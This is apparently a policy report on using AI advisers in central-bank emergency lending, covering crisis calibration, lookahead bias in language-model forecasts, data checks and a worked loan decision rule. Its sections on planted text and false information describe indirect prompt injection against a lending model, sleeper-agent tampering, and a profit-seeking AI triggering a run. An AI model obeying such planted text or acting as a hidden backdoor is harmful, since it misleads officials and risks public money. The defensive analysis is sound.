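A model can be well calibrated over many years, meaning its stated probabilities match how often runs happen, and still be badly wrong in a crisis. For example, in a country with 100 banks and 43 years of records, including one crisis year, a model might give every bank a 2 percent chance of a run in every year.

| | Cases (banks × years) | Stated chance of a run | Runs predicted | Actual runs | Actual rate |
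|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 calm years | 4,200 | 2% | 84 | 46 | 1.1% |
| 1 crisis year | 100 | 2% | 2 | 40 | 40% |
| All 43 years | 4,300 | 2% | 86 | 86 | 2% |

The model looks perfect over the whole period because it predicted 86 runs and there were 86, but in the crisis year it predicted two and there were 40. A real model would give different banks different probabilities, but its total could still look right if many small overestimates in calm years cancelled out one large underestimate in a crisis. An official who used that underestimate to size a loan would make the loan too small.

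Average accuracy hides the failure because the crisis year supplies only 100 of the 4,300 cases. It can even be higher for the less useful model. A model that never predicts a run makes 86 mistakes and is right 98 percent of the time. Suppose a rival model catches 30 of the 40 runs in the crisis year, but misses all 46 runs in the calm years and raises one false alarm in each of those years. It makes 98 mistakes and is right 97.7 percent of the time. A developer who chose the higher score would reject the model that a lender of last resort needs. Training can also favour the less useful model, since models commonly learn by reducing their average error. An authority should therefore ask for the crisis results separately, even though they will be very uncertain with so few crises.

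### What a language model can learn from written history

This applies most clearly to a model trained on numerical data. A large language model has also learned from Bagehot, official inquiries into failed banks and economic papers on why depositors run, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from past prices. It might work out that start-ups with the same investors could all withdraw their deposits on the same day, even though no large bank had ever lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

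Drawing on written history is a good way to address the rarity of crises, because the record goes back long before 1970. It also partly addresses the differences between crises, because the same mechanism can recur even when the details change. It is a less convincing guide to how today's depositors will react to each other or to a new policy. In Anand and colleagues' investment game, copies of one language model calculated the payoffs almost perfectly but still disagreed about whether the others would run.

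Histories of financial crises are also biased, because historians write mostly about crises that happened and can pick out the warnings that turned out to matter. An official sees those warnings mixed with many others that will come to nothing, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect that any attempt to monitor the whole system would produce mostly false alarms. A model that has learned from these histories may therefore be too quick to diagnose a crisis.

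The fairest way to test a language model's forecasts is to collect them before anyone knows the answer. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate sixteen American economic indicators, such as inflation and retail sales, every hour until the official release. Over six months, the best of them, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, on a score that gave more weight to indicators that move share prices more. This is a strong result, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. But professional economists already estimate figures like last month's retail sales well, and that task is very different from estimating whether a bank's depositors will withdraw their money tomorrow.

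Researchers at central banks have tried to use AI to anticipate financial stress. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Godoy de Araujo and colleagues combine a neural network with a language model to predict stress in currency markets, which they describe as a "largely elusive goal" so far. For a working paper published by the ECB (2026), researchers had language models read financial news from 2005 to 2026 and estimate how severe and how likely various triggers of financial trouble were. The resulting indicator rose before the 2008 crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026).

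Today's language models have also learned from texts written after 2008. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives nearly this example: a model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify a housing article from that year as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the crash might classify it as negative. Unless researchers can rule out this effect of hindsight, an indicator's success before 2008 is weaker evidence than its performance from now on.

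### When the model remembers how the crisis ended

Danielsson and Uthemann ran into a small version of this problem when they asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships, as the program EURISKO did. ChatGPT gave a sensible, nuanced answer. But the EURISKO story is famous and was probably in the training data, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT would have answered as well without having seen the story.

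Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model saw the outcome during training, nobody can tell from a correct "forecast" whether it came from skill or memory. They asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent after, so the instruction apparently made no difference. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right 40 percent of the time. That figure is rough because it covers fewer than ten quarters, but a fall that large is hard to explain without memory.

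Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found a similar gap. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for hourly forecasts of American inflation from May 2024 to June 2025, and also had it "forecast" earlier years as if it did not know what came next. They compared both sets with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimates. The model's average squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's for January 2019 to April 2023, which its training data covered, and 7.3 times the Cleveland Fed's in the real forecasts.

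When GPT-4 Turbo had to imagine that it was May 2021, 17.5 percent of its inflation forecasts for the following May were exactly 8.6 percent. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.5 percent. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and worked without web search, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer models with search forecast much better. But newer models have also learned from the past, so tests on past events would still overstate how well they forecast.

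Lookahead bias varies from case to case, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) present a way to measure it in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares roughly quadrupled on news of a government loan, the model assigned a 99.99 percent probability to a rise. For dates after its training data ended, it nearly always answered "unknown".

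Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share prices from headlines. Its predictions worked better for the companies and dates that it remembered. A typical increase in recall (one standard deviation) made the link between prediction and outcome look about a third stronger. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead reduced the influence of remembered outcomes while the models wrote their answers. They tested five fairly small models in simulated trading on past data, and the most affected model's average returns fell by 67.1 percent.

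A model's memory can also be wrong. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 mixed the first published figures for economic growth with later revisions. It also misjudged when statistics came out, so on a typical day it was likely to treat some unpublished figures as already available. These errors would spoil an hour-by-hour replay of a crisis, because officials at the time had only the first figures. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with market prices and finds that confident false memories do more damage than gaps in memory.

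All of this evidence concerns share prices, inflation and economic growth rather than emergency lending, though people also write a great deal about bank failures.

### Checks before relying on a model

An authority that trains its own statistical model can leave a crisis out of the training data and then test the model on it. The authority has to leave out the whole crisis, because a model trained on half the banks from 2008 has learned about that crisis before it is tested on the other half. Repeating this for every crisis in the records gives only a handful of results, but they are more relevant than thousands from calm years.

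A central bank can't do this with a commercial language model, because it doesn't control the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers a partial substitute, twelve language models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. The 2022 model could be given the file on SVB without having learned that the bank failed. But each model has only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models, so a poor answer from one would be weak evidence of how a commercial model would perform. Even the oldest has learned from accounts of the 2008 crisis. Waiting for crises that happen after a commercial model's training ends avoids the memory problem but yields very few cases, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a small sample cannot reliably separate skill from memory.

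Hiding names and dates is easier but less reliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's investor call with all names, places, dates and numbers removed. The model still identified the company, the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping names between documents instead of deleting them, so that the clues conflict.

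However, the more thoroughly testers disguise a file, the less useful it becomes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that language models predicted credit downgrades much better from original texts than from anonymised ones, and that memory of the outcomes did not explain the difference. The names and numbers had carried real information. In a file on SVB, for example, mentioning the many uninsured deposits from technology start-ups practically identifies the bank, but omitting them leaves out the reason for the run. Testers should at least ask the model to name the bank and discard the case if it can, although a failure to name the bank doesn't prove that memory played no part.

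Testing a model on an invented crisis prevents it from relying on knowledge of how the crisis ended. But the testers also invent the ending, so a high score may only mean that the model's answers match their theory of bank runs. Invented cases are better for checking whether the advice changes when it should. Testers could write two versions of a case that differ only in whether the central bank has promised to value bonds at par, and see whether the model's estimate of withdrawals changes in a sensible direction. They should also include alarming cases in which no crisis follows, because a model that always recommends a loan would pass a test containing only disasters.

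The authority should also decide in advance when to withhold the model's advice. If the largest one-day withdrawal in the training data was 10 percent of deposits, for example, it could withhold the model's forecast once withdrawals pass that level. SVB would have passed it during the Thursday of its run. The limit should be in the software around the model, because Danielsson and Uthemann warn that such systems produce an answer even when they have very little basis for one. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for economic figures up to 2027 and told it always to give an answer, it supplied the figures, although its training data ended in 2024. Llama often chose "unknown" when Gao and colleagues allowed it, so an explicit option to decline may help, at least with questions of fact.

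A limit of this kind removes the forecast just when officials most want one, so they need a plan for deciding without it. The adviser could still list the bank's collateral after it stops estimating the chance of a run, because a custody agreement means the same thing in a crisis as on any other day.

Once the model is in use, the authority must watch for signs of distribution shift. Crises are too rare for this, so it helps to track smaller forecasts that officials can check quickly, such as how much depositors will withdraw in the next hour or what a bond will sell for tomorrow. The size of the errors alone can mislead. In the inflation study, GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error fell by more than half between the remembered years and the real forecasts, because inflation had become steadier and easier to predict. It was clear that the model was doing worse only when its errors were compared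 with the Cleveland Fed's. An authority could run a simple forecasting rule alongside its AI adviser to provide a similar comparison. If both suddenly start making larger errors, conditions have probably changed.

The model itself can also change. Alam and colleagues found that OpenAI had stated two different dates for the end of GPT-4 Turbo's training data, and they warn that suppliers may roll out updates automatically and in stages. A central bank should therefore record which version produced each piece of advice and rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the version changes.

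## Checking data that borrowers and attackers can influence

A model that does well in every test can still give bad advice if someone gives it wrong figures. In an emergency, many of the figures come from the bank that wants the loan. The rest come from markets, supervisors and the press, and other people may gain from distorting these figures. The table lists the main inputs to a lending recommendation, with rough estimates of how long officials would need to check each one.

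| Input | Who gains from distorting it | Time to check | Likely error in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's cash | The borrower | Minutes, if the cash is at the central bank | A loan that is too small or too late |
| Pending withdrawals | The borrower | Hours | A loan of the wrong size |
| Borrower's losses and capital | The borrower | Weeks | A loan to an insolvent bank |
| Collateral valuations | The borrower and any valuer it pays | Minutes for traded bonds, weeks for unusual loans | Too large a loan against the collateral |
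| Market prices | Traders who have bet on a fall or a rescue | Seconds for the price, days for the reason behind it | Support for a market that has fallen for good reason |
| Supervisory files | The bank, which supplied much of the content | Already to hand, but possibly months old | Treating a weak bank as sound |
| News and social media | Short sellers (traders who profit when a price falls), rivals, hostile states | Minutes to days | Seeing a run that isn't happening, or missing one that is |

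Wrong information can reach an AI adviser in four ways. Data reported honestly may arrive late, a borrower may report selectively, someone may move a price or start a rumour to force an intervention, or someone may plant text for an AI system to read. A defence against one often doesn't protect against the others.

### Honest figures that arrive late

Signature Bank failed two days after SVB. Its federal supervisor, the FDIC, rated its overall condition satisfactory from 2017 until Saturday 11 March 2023, when it cut the rating to the worst of five grades. The state closed the bank on Sunday. Signature had also counted as well capitalised on the official measure, according to the FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2023). Nobody had falsified anything, but an AI adviser that read the file on Friday might still have concluded that Signature was a safe borrower.

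The FDIC (2023) reviewed its own work and partly blamed a staff shortage. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the large-bank examiner posts in its New York office had been vacant or filled temporarily. The examiners had still recorded a warning in 2019, when they downgraded Signature's liquidity to "needs improvement". An adviser should therefore date every figure it uses and report the separate grades as well as the overall one.

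Estimates of withdrawals go out of date much faster. Over the weekend, Signature's estimate of pending withdrawals rose from $2 billion to $7.9 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *FDIC says Signature Bank failed due to mismanagement, risky crypto deposits*. The article names the wrong emergency lender, so its figures may also be wrong. If they are right, a loan based on the first estimate would have been $5.9 billion too small.

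American Banker's *Signature Bank was seized after leaders caused 'crisis of confidence'* reports that New York's regulator said Signature had "failed to provide reliable and consistent data". This may have happened without deceit, because withdrawal requests keep arriving during a run and a badly managed bank may not know its own position. Officials can ask for the individual payment orders behind the withdrawal total, which are harder to manipulate and show when each request came in.

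### What a borrower chooses to report

Before a bank asks for help, it wants to look as if it needs none. Once it asks, it has a reason to stress how urgently it needs cash and to play down any sign that it is insolvent.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, acted on the first kind of incentive. It regularly raised cash by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back, which accountants normally treat as borrowing. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman recorded some of these deals as sales, used the cash to pay off other debts, and bought the securities back a few days later. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found in 2010 that this had removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008. Making accounts look better on reporting dates is called window dressing.

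Banks also misreported their borrowing rates. LIBOR, then the main benchmark for short-term loans, was an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow. In 2012, British and American authorities fined Barclays partly because it had submitted rates that were too low during the crisis, fearing that honest rates would make it look short of funds. A model that used LIBOR to measure stress among banks would have underestimated it.

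Selective reporting can also be legal. Signature spent months trying to persuade the Fed to accept a type of loan it had ruled ineligible as collateral. The bank hired two law firms to make the case and tried again on its last weekend, according to the FDIC review quoted in bankregblog's *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*. An AI adviser that read only the lawyers' arguments would have seen one side of the dispute.

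Language models may not be able to reliably spot a misleading account from what managers say. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements* (2026) tested whether transcripts of companies' calls with investors help to predict which companies will later have to correct their accounts. Adding the transcripts to other public information did not detectably improve the predictions, and a model given only the company's name did almost as well as one given the full transcript.

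A confident tone may mislead the model. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cases in which models treated a positive tone, or a larger number of statements, as evidence that a company was strong. A central bank can test its AI adviser for this weakness with a method from *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which keeps the figures in a transcript fixed and rewrites only the language. The adviser has the weakness if it gives a loan application a better recommendation when the same figures are presented in more confident language.

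### Rumours and price moves that force a response

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that anyone who knows in advance that a market will come under stress can profit from it, and that some traders have created stress deliberately. They also worry that an AI system told to maximise profit might set off a run or a fire sale to profit from the resulting bailout. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how often this happens.

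In March 2008, shares in the British bank HBOS fell sharply on a false rumour that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. The Bank, unusually, denied it. Britain's financial regulator investigated and found no evidence of a concerted attempt to profit from the rumour. That October, HBOS began borrowing from the Bank in secret. An AI adviser could have correctly dismissed the rumour in March and still been wrong to conclude that HBOS was sound.

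Even experts repeat false stories. The policy brief *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) states as fact that Nathan Rothschild crashed the London stock market with false news from Waterloo. Danielsson and Uthemann were more cautious in an earlier paper, where they wrote that he "supposedly" used pigeons to get the first news of the battle so that he could manipulate the market. Historians trace the legend to an antisemitic pamphlet of 1846. A language model trained on the brief could repeat the story as fact.

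A rumour can also cause the run it describes. Signature lost 20 percent of its deposits in one day, which New York's regulator attributed partly to the "rapid spread of information and rumors" on social media, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Identifies Factors Leading to Signature Bank Failure*. Officials therefore need to know whether money is leaving as well as whether the rumour is true. They may have little time to find out. Hernández de Cos warned in his Vienna lecture that misinformation could force policymakers to respond faster than in the past, The Standard reported.

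He also said that high public debt makes it harder to tell a malfunctioning market from investors' legitimate worries about government finances. A falling price looks the same in both cases, and also when somebody is pushing it down on purpose. The problem would get worse if central banks adopted Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal for facilities that open automatically when a market indicator crosses a threshold, because traders would know exactly how far they had to push the indicator.

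### Text planted for an AI system to read

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. Someone who expects a central bank's model to read a web page, an email or a company filing can include text meant to change the model's answer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A borrower might use it to get a loan, and a short seller or a hostile state might use it to stop one. There is no publicly known case of it affecting an emergency lending decision.

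Fact-checking is only a partial defence, because planted text doesn't have to contain a false claim about the bank. The model that reads outside documents should therefore not be able to move money or collateral, or see confidential files that it doesn't need. Officials should also be able to trace each claim in its advice to a particular document.

Danielsson and Uthemann also raise the possibility that somebody has tampered with the model itself. They cite research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they receive a particular instruction and then give deceptive answers. Inspecting the borrower's documents would not necessarily reveal such tampering, but consulting a second model from a different supplier might. They recommend taking advice from several suppliers on important questions.

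### How language models handle false financial information

Recent tests of how language models handle false information use texts about shares and general financial claims, not applications for emergency loans. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) used 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each several pages long and opening with the analyst's rating of the shares as bullish, neutral or bearish. They changed only that rating, then asked the models to rate the shares themselves.

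GPT-5 gave the planted rating in 33.5 percent of cases, and the other models ranged from about 11 to 60 percent. Some of these matches would have happened without the planted rating. When Hu and Zhao removed it, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in about 13 percent of cases, so coincidence can explain less than half of GPT-5's matches. One false sentence apparently changed its conclusion in roughly a fifth of the reports. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Models released since then may do better, but a central bank shouldn't assume so without testing them.

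Deleting every sentence with strongly opinionated wording before the model reads a document helps a little. When Hu and Zhao did this, GPT-4's accuracy in predicting share performance rose by about two percentage points, and GPT-5's by about half a point. But this method would not remove a false number in a neutral sentence.

In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models single paragraphs of financial news and asked whether someone had altered them. The alterations were false numbers, reversed claims, exaggerated tone and invented causes. GPT-5.2 was right 45.7 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and the best model was right 53.6 percent of the time. The scores were low partly because the task is close to impossible. If someone changes revenue growth from 8 percent to 28 percent in an otherwise normal paragraph, even a careful human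 reader may have no way of knowing.

When the models had the original next to the altered version, GPT-5.2 correctly named the type of alteration 96.8 percent of the time. That was a different task, since the models did not have to detect whether anything had changed. But the contrast suggests that officials should give an AI adviser both the borrower's list of collateral and the custodian's list and ask where they differ, instead of asking whether the borrower's list looks right.

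Telling a model to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to judge 144 financial claims, 121 of them false. The models scored above 0.85 out of 1 on the false claims, on a measure that combines the share of false claims they caught with how often they were right when they called a claim false. But a model that called every claim false would have scored 0.91. The models did much worse on the true claims, and tended to become even more sceptical when told to judge as an ordinary investor or as someone who follows the crowd. In a crisis, a model this sceptical might dismiss a true report that depositors are withdrawing their money.

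### How a borrower learns what the model rewards

A borrower can influence the authority's model without attacking it by learning which kinds of application the model rates highly. A bank that applies several times can compare its successful applications with its unsuccessful ones, and it can hire the authority's former staff. If the authority uses a commercial language model, the bank can probably buy access to the same one, test a draft application on it, and revise the draft until the answer is favourable.

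Every statement in the final version might be true, but the application would still have become a worse guide to the bank's condition, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Danielsson and Uthemann write that regulated firms' systems produce the reports that authorities require while optimising against those same requirements. A firm might, for example, use AI to find a derivatives contract that works like borrowing but counts for less under the leverage limit. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a study of companies that exaggerate their use of AI, argues that any fixed rule for screening text soon becomes ineffective because companies can use AI to keep rewriting their disclosures.

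Keeping the model secret slows this learning but cannot stop it. Each approval or refusal reveals something about the model, and the authority may have to explain its decisions to a court or legislature. Too much secrecy also harms honest banks, which need to know the collateral rules in advance to prepare. A sensible compromise is to publish the collateral rules but vary the spot checks without warning.

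It also helps to give most weight to figures that are hard to fake. A bank can easily improve the wording of its application, but it has to find more money to raise its balance at the central bank. It might borrow that money for a day, so officials should look at the balance over several weeks.

### What to check in the first hours

Officials should start with the figures held by someone other than the borrower. The central bank can read the borrower's cash balance from its own books and see large payments leaving through its own payment system. The custodian can confirm which securities exist, and other lenders can confirm which ones they already have a claim on. Officials should contact these institutions using details they already have on file, not details in the borrower's message. They also need to check that the second source is independent, because ten news articles can all be based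 on one anonymous post.

The next group contains figures that matter but that nobody can confirm in time, such as withdrawals due tomorrow. Officials should replace the borrower's estimate with a bad case and see whether the advice changes. Suppose a bank has $5 billion in confirmed cash and $40 billion in deposits, and says that customers will withdraw $3 billion on Monday. If that is right, it doesn't need a loan. But SVB's customers asked for a quarter of all deposits in a day, which here would be $10 billion and would leave the bank $5 billion short. The advice depends on the unconfirmed figure, so officials should spend the next hour on it. If the bank had $12 billion in cash, it could cover the bad case too, and officials could turn to other figures. The worst case is higher than a quarter, since SVB's managers expected far larger withdrawals on the second day.

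The same approach works for collateral. According to CryptoSlate, some of Signature's assets would have taken several weeks to review. For a loan needed that night, officials could value such assets at zero and count them later if they pass review. This protects public money but may mean refusing a solvent bank, so decision-makers should see how much collateral they have left out and why.

Material such as anonymous posts, share ratings, documents of unknown origin, and the managers' own opinion that their bank is solvent should not affect the size of the loan. A rumour is still a good reason to look at the payment data, so a person or a separate system should keep watching the news. Before officials act, they can rerun the adviser several times, leaving out a different unconfirmed document each time. If leaving out a document changes the recommendation, somebody should read that document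 in full.

Much of this would be easier if banks had practised producing the figures. After Signature failed, New York's regulator said it was considering testing whether banks can collect and produce accurate data quickly in a crisis, according to Finadium.

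## A worked example of turning an AI estimate into a loan

Once officials have checked what they can, an AI adviser might put the probability that the borrower is solvent at 75 percent. Officials then need a way to turn that number into a decision, and they need to know what it measures, because in a run a bank's solvency depends partly on whether the central bank lends.

### Why solvency is hard to judge in a run

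A solvent bank can become insolvent by selling its loans in a hurry. An AI adviser that valued the loans at panic prices would classify such a bank as insolvent before the sale, and if the central bank refused to lend for that reason, the estimate would come true. So officials should ask how likely the bank's assets are to eventually cover its debts if the central bank lends tonight.

Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, called it a myth that central banks can generally tell illiquid banks from insolvent ones. A bank with good collateral can normally borrow from other banks, and would rather do that than be seen asking the central bank. If it asks anyway, it has probably run short of good collateral and other lenders have refused it unsecured loans, presumably because they doubt it will survive. The request therefore carries "at least a whiff of suspicion of insolvency",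 and the central bank can't confirm or dismiss that suspicion in the time it has.

He gives one famous exception. On 20 November 1985, a computer fault left the Bank of New York able to pay for the Treasury bonds it bought but unable to collect payment for those it sold. The bank was plainly solvent, and other banks held the missing cash, but the sum was too large for any one of them to lend and a joint loan would have taken too long to arrange. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money overnight. At the other extreme, Goodhart thinks that a central bank can refuse some requests outright. For cases in between, Goodhart (2017) calls even the definition of solvency "fuzzy" in *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard*.

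Goodhart's argument suggests one reason an AI estimate could be too high. A model trained on the accounts of all banks might show that 75 percent of those with figures similar to the applicant's were solvent. But the applicant has also failed to borrow elsewhere, and the share could be much lower among banks that have failed to do so.

*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) presents a model in which a solvent bank can fail because its investors expect one another to withdraw. Rochet and Vives were answering economists who argued that a solvent bank can always borrow in a modern money market, so only insolvent banks need a lender of last resort. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion to investors who can all withdraw, and has $10 billion in cash and a book of loans that would fetch only 80 percent of their eventual value in a quick sale. The bank is solvent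 if the loans will eventually bring in at least $90 billion. To repay every investor at once, it needs loans worth at least $112.5 billion, since 80 percent of that is $90 billion. If its loans are worth between $90 billion and $112.5 billion, the bank is solvent but survives only if enough investors stay.

Each investor in the model has a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of what the loans are worth. An investor with a low estimate reasons that other people's estimates are probably low too, and withdraws their money. If the estimates are precise enough, there is a single cutoff, say $100 billion, below which the bank fails. (In the investment game that Anand and colleagues gave to language models, everyone saw the same figure, and theory allowed two outcomes.) With that cutoff, a bank with loans worth $95 billion is solvent but fails unless the central bank lends.

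This restores the case for lending to solvent banks, but the ones that need the loan are only just solvent, which makes them hard to identify. An adviser would have to value the loans on their books to within a few percent to tell them from insolvent banks, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether an AI system can do that.

### The probability at which lending pays

Officials who can't settle the question can still weigh the two possible mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a bank asks for $20 billion and offers collateral valued at $28 billion. After a 25 percent haircut, the collateral supports a loan of up to $21 billion, so the request is within the rules.

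If the bank is solvent, it repays the loan and the central bank loses nothing. If it is insolvent, assume its collateral turns out to be worth 40 percent less than the valuation. The haircut on the $20 billion loan covers a fall of only about 29 percent. The central bank sells the collateral for $16.8 billion and, if it can recover nothing else, loses $3.2 billion.

The loan also keeps a failed bank open. Its managers may renew bad loans to avoid admitting the losses, or gamble on a recovery. If this delay in resolution destroys another $2.8 billion, lending to an insolvent bank costs $6 billion in all.

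Refusing to lend to an insolvent bank adds nothing to losses that have already happened, but refusing to lend to a solvent one has a cost, R, in billions of dollars. R includes the value lost when the bank sells good loans cheaply, and the harm to its customers and to other banks.

If *p* is the probability that the bank is solvent, the expected cost of lending is 6 × (1 − *p*) and the expected cost of refusing is R × *p*. Lending is cheaper when

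6 × (1 − *p*) < R × *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 6 / (6 + R).

If R is $30 billion, officials should lend if the probability of solvency is above 6/36, or about 17 percent. If R is $4 billion, the threshold is 6/10, or 60 percent.

Santos and Suarez (2019) derive a rule of the same form in *Liquidity standards and the value of an informed lender of last resort*, for a central bank that must decide before it knows whether a bank's assets are sound. In their version, the cost of each mistake is the difference between what the assets bring in if the bank continues and what they fetch if it closes at once.

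### When an overconfident estimate changes the choice

Suppose the AI adviser estimates a 75 percent chance that the bank is solvent, but only half of the banks it has given that estimate proved solvent. Its estimates are poorly calibrated, and the true probability for this bank is 50 percent. The table shows the expected costs in billions of dollars.

| Cost of refusing a solvent bank (R) | Probability of solvency | Cost of lending | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
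|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% (stated) | 1.5 | 22.5 | Lend |
| 30 | 50% (true) | 3 | 15 | Lend |
| 4 | 75% (stated) | 1.5 | 3 | Lend |
| 4 | 50% (true) | 3 | 2 | Refuse |

If R is $30 billion, officials who accept the adviser's estimate underestimate their likely losses by half but still make the right choice. If R is $4 billion, they lend at an expected cost of $3 billion when refusing would have cost $2 billion, so the error costs $1 billion on average. The 25-point error changes the decision only in the second case, because only there does the threshold lie between the stated probability and the true one. Officials should work out the threshold before they debate the estimate.

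### What a check is worth, and what it costs to wait

If the true probability of solvency is 50 percent and R is $4 billion, officials with no further information should refuse the loan, at an expected cost of $2 billion. A perfect check of whether the bank was solvent would let them avoid both mistakes, so it is worth $2 billion. If R is $30 billion, they should lend, at an expected cost of $3 billion, and the same check is worth $3 billion. An official who believed the 75 percent estimate would value the check at only $1.5 billion in either case, so overconfident advice makes checking look less worthwhile than it is.

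The bank may fail during the check, though. Suppose the chance of that is 20 percent. With R at $30 billion, the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 0.2 × 30, or $3 billion, which equals the value of the check. If the danger is any greater, officials should lend at once. With R at $4 billion, the same danger costs only $0.4 billion, and without the check officials would refuse the loan and the bank would fail anyway. Waiting for the check therefore makes more sense when a failure would do less harm.

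The wait does a second kind of harm if the bank turns out to be insolvent. König, Mayer and Pothier (2022), in *Optimal timing of policy interventions in troubled banks*, point out that uninsured creditors use the time to withdraw their money, which leaves fewer assets to cover the insured deposits. They give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender. In 2008 its supervisors examined its books ahead of schedule and cut its rating from the second-best grade to the worst. Uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw once the trouble became public, and the FDIC took over only afterwards. The failure cost the FDIC about $12 billion, a record at the time.

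In their model, news about the bank's solvency arrives at random, and the authority closes the bank once the cost of further withdrawals exceeds the value of waiting for news. The faster news tends to arrive, the longer the authority should be willing to wait, because each extra hour is more likely to bring news that settles whether the bank is solvent. An AI adviser that speeds up the examination of a loan book could therefore justify a longer wait before closing a bank.

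Officials can put a rough value on that speed. Suppose the bank's own cash will last one day, and a check takes two days on average but could finish at any moment. Under Santos and Suarez's assumption about how news arrives, the chance of an answer within the day is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent. With R at $4 billion, a check that would be worth $2 billion if it finished in time is worth about $0.8 billion at those odds. If AI halves the average time to one day, the chance rises to 63 percent and the value to about $1.3 billion.

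A bank that holds enough cash for two days gets the same improvement without any AI. Santos and Suarez argue for requiring banks to hold cash or other liquid assets for this reason, although such assets earn less than loans. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), however, use a game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. If depositors with AI tools empty the bank in half a day, the chance that the faster check finishes in time falls back to 39 percent.

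Depositors may also react to the delay. In a theoretical model, Schilling (*Pitfalls and Optimal Design of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*) finds that late emergency lending can set off panic withdrawals even when the bank's assets are sound and the central bank can lend without limit. The delay shifts losses onto the depositors who stay, which gives them a reason to withdraw too.

### Choices between lending and refusing

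If the bank needs only $5 billion to get through the next day, the central bank could also lend just that amount against the full $28 billion of collateral while the check continues. The collateral would still cover the loan if its value fell by 40 percent. König and colleagues find that such support preserves the value of waiting, because the bank no longer has to sell assets cheaply to pay depositors who leave. But the depositors who withdraw the $5 billion escape any later losses, which the deposit insurer may have to bear. Santos and Suarez also considered temporary loans and found that they do not necessarily do better than a single irreversible decision.

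Alternatively, the central bank could cap the loan at $16.8 billion, which the collateral would cover even after the fall. An adviser that offered only "lend" or "refuse" would miss this option. The cap removes the $3.2 billion loss and leaves only the $2.8 billion cost of delayed resolution, so the threshold with R at $4 billion drops from 60 percent to 41 percent. At a true probability of 50 percent, officials should now lend. This assumes that $16.8 billion is enough to save a solvent bank. If it might not be, the smaller loan is still better than refusing as long as it has more than a 70 percent chance of being enough.

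A guarantee can stop a run with less cash or none, because depositors who feel safe have no reason to withdraw their money. Goodhart notes that central banks have often guaranteed other people's loans to a troubled bank instead of lending their own money. If the central bank guaranteed a private loan of $20 billion on the same collateral, it would still owe $3.2 billion if the bank was insolvent, so the threshold would not change. A guarantee to all depositors could cost far more, since it would cover all deposits that the bank's assets could not repay. The government could also buy new shares in the bank. In König and colleagues' model, this is the better choice when the smallest purchase that would restore the bank's access to funding is less than the expected loss on emergency loans.

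### Costs missing from the rule

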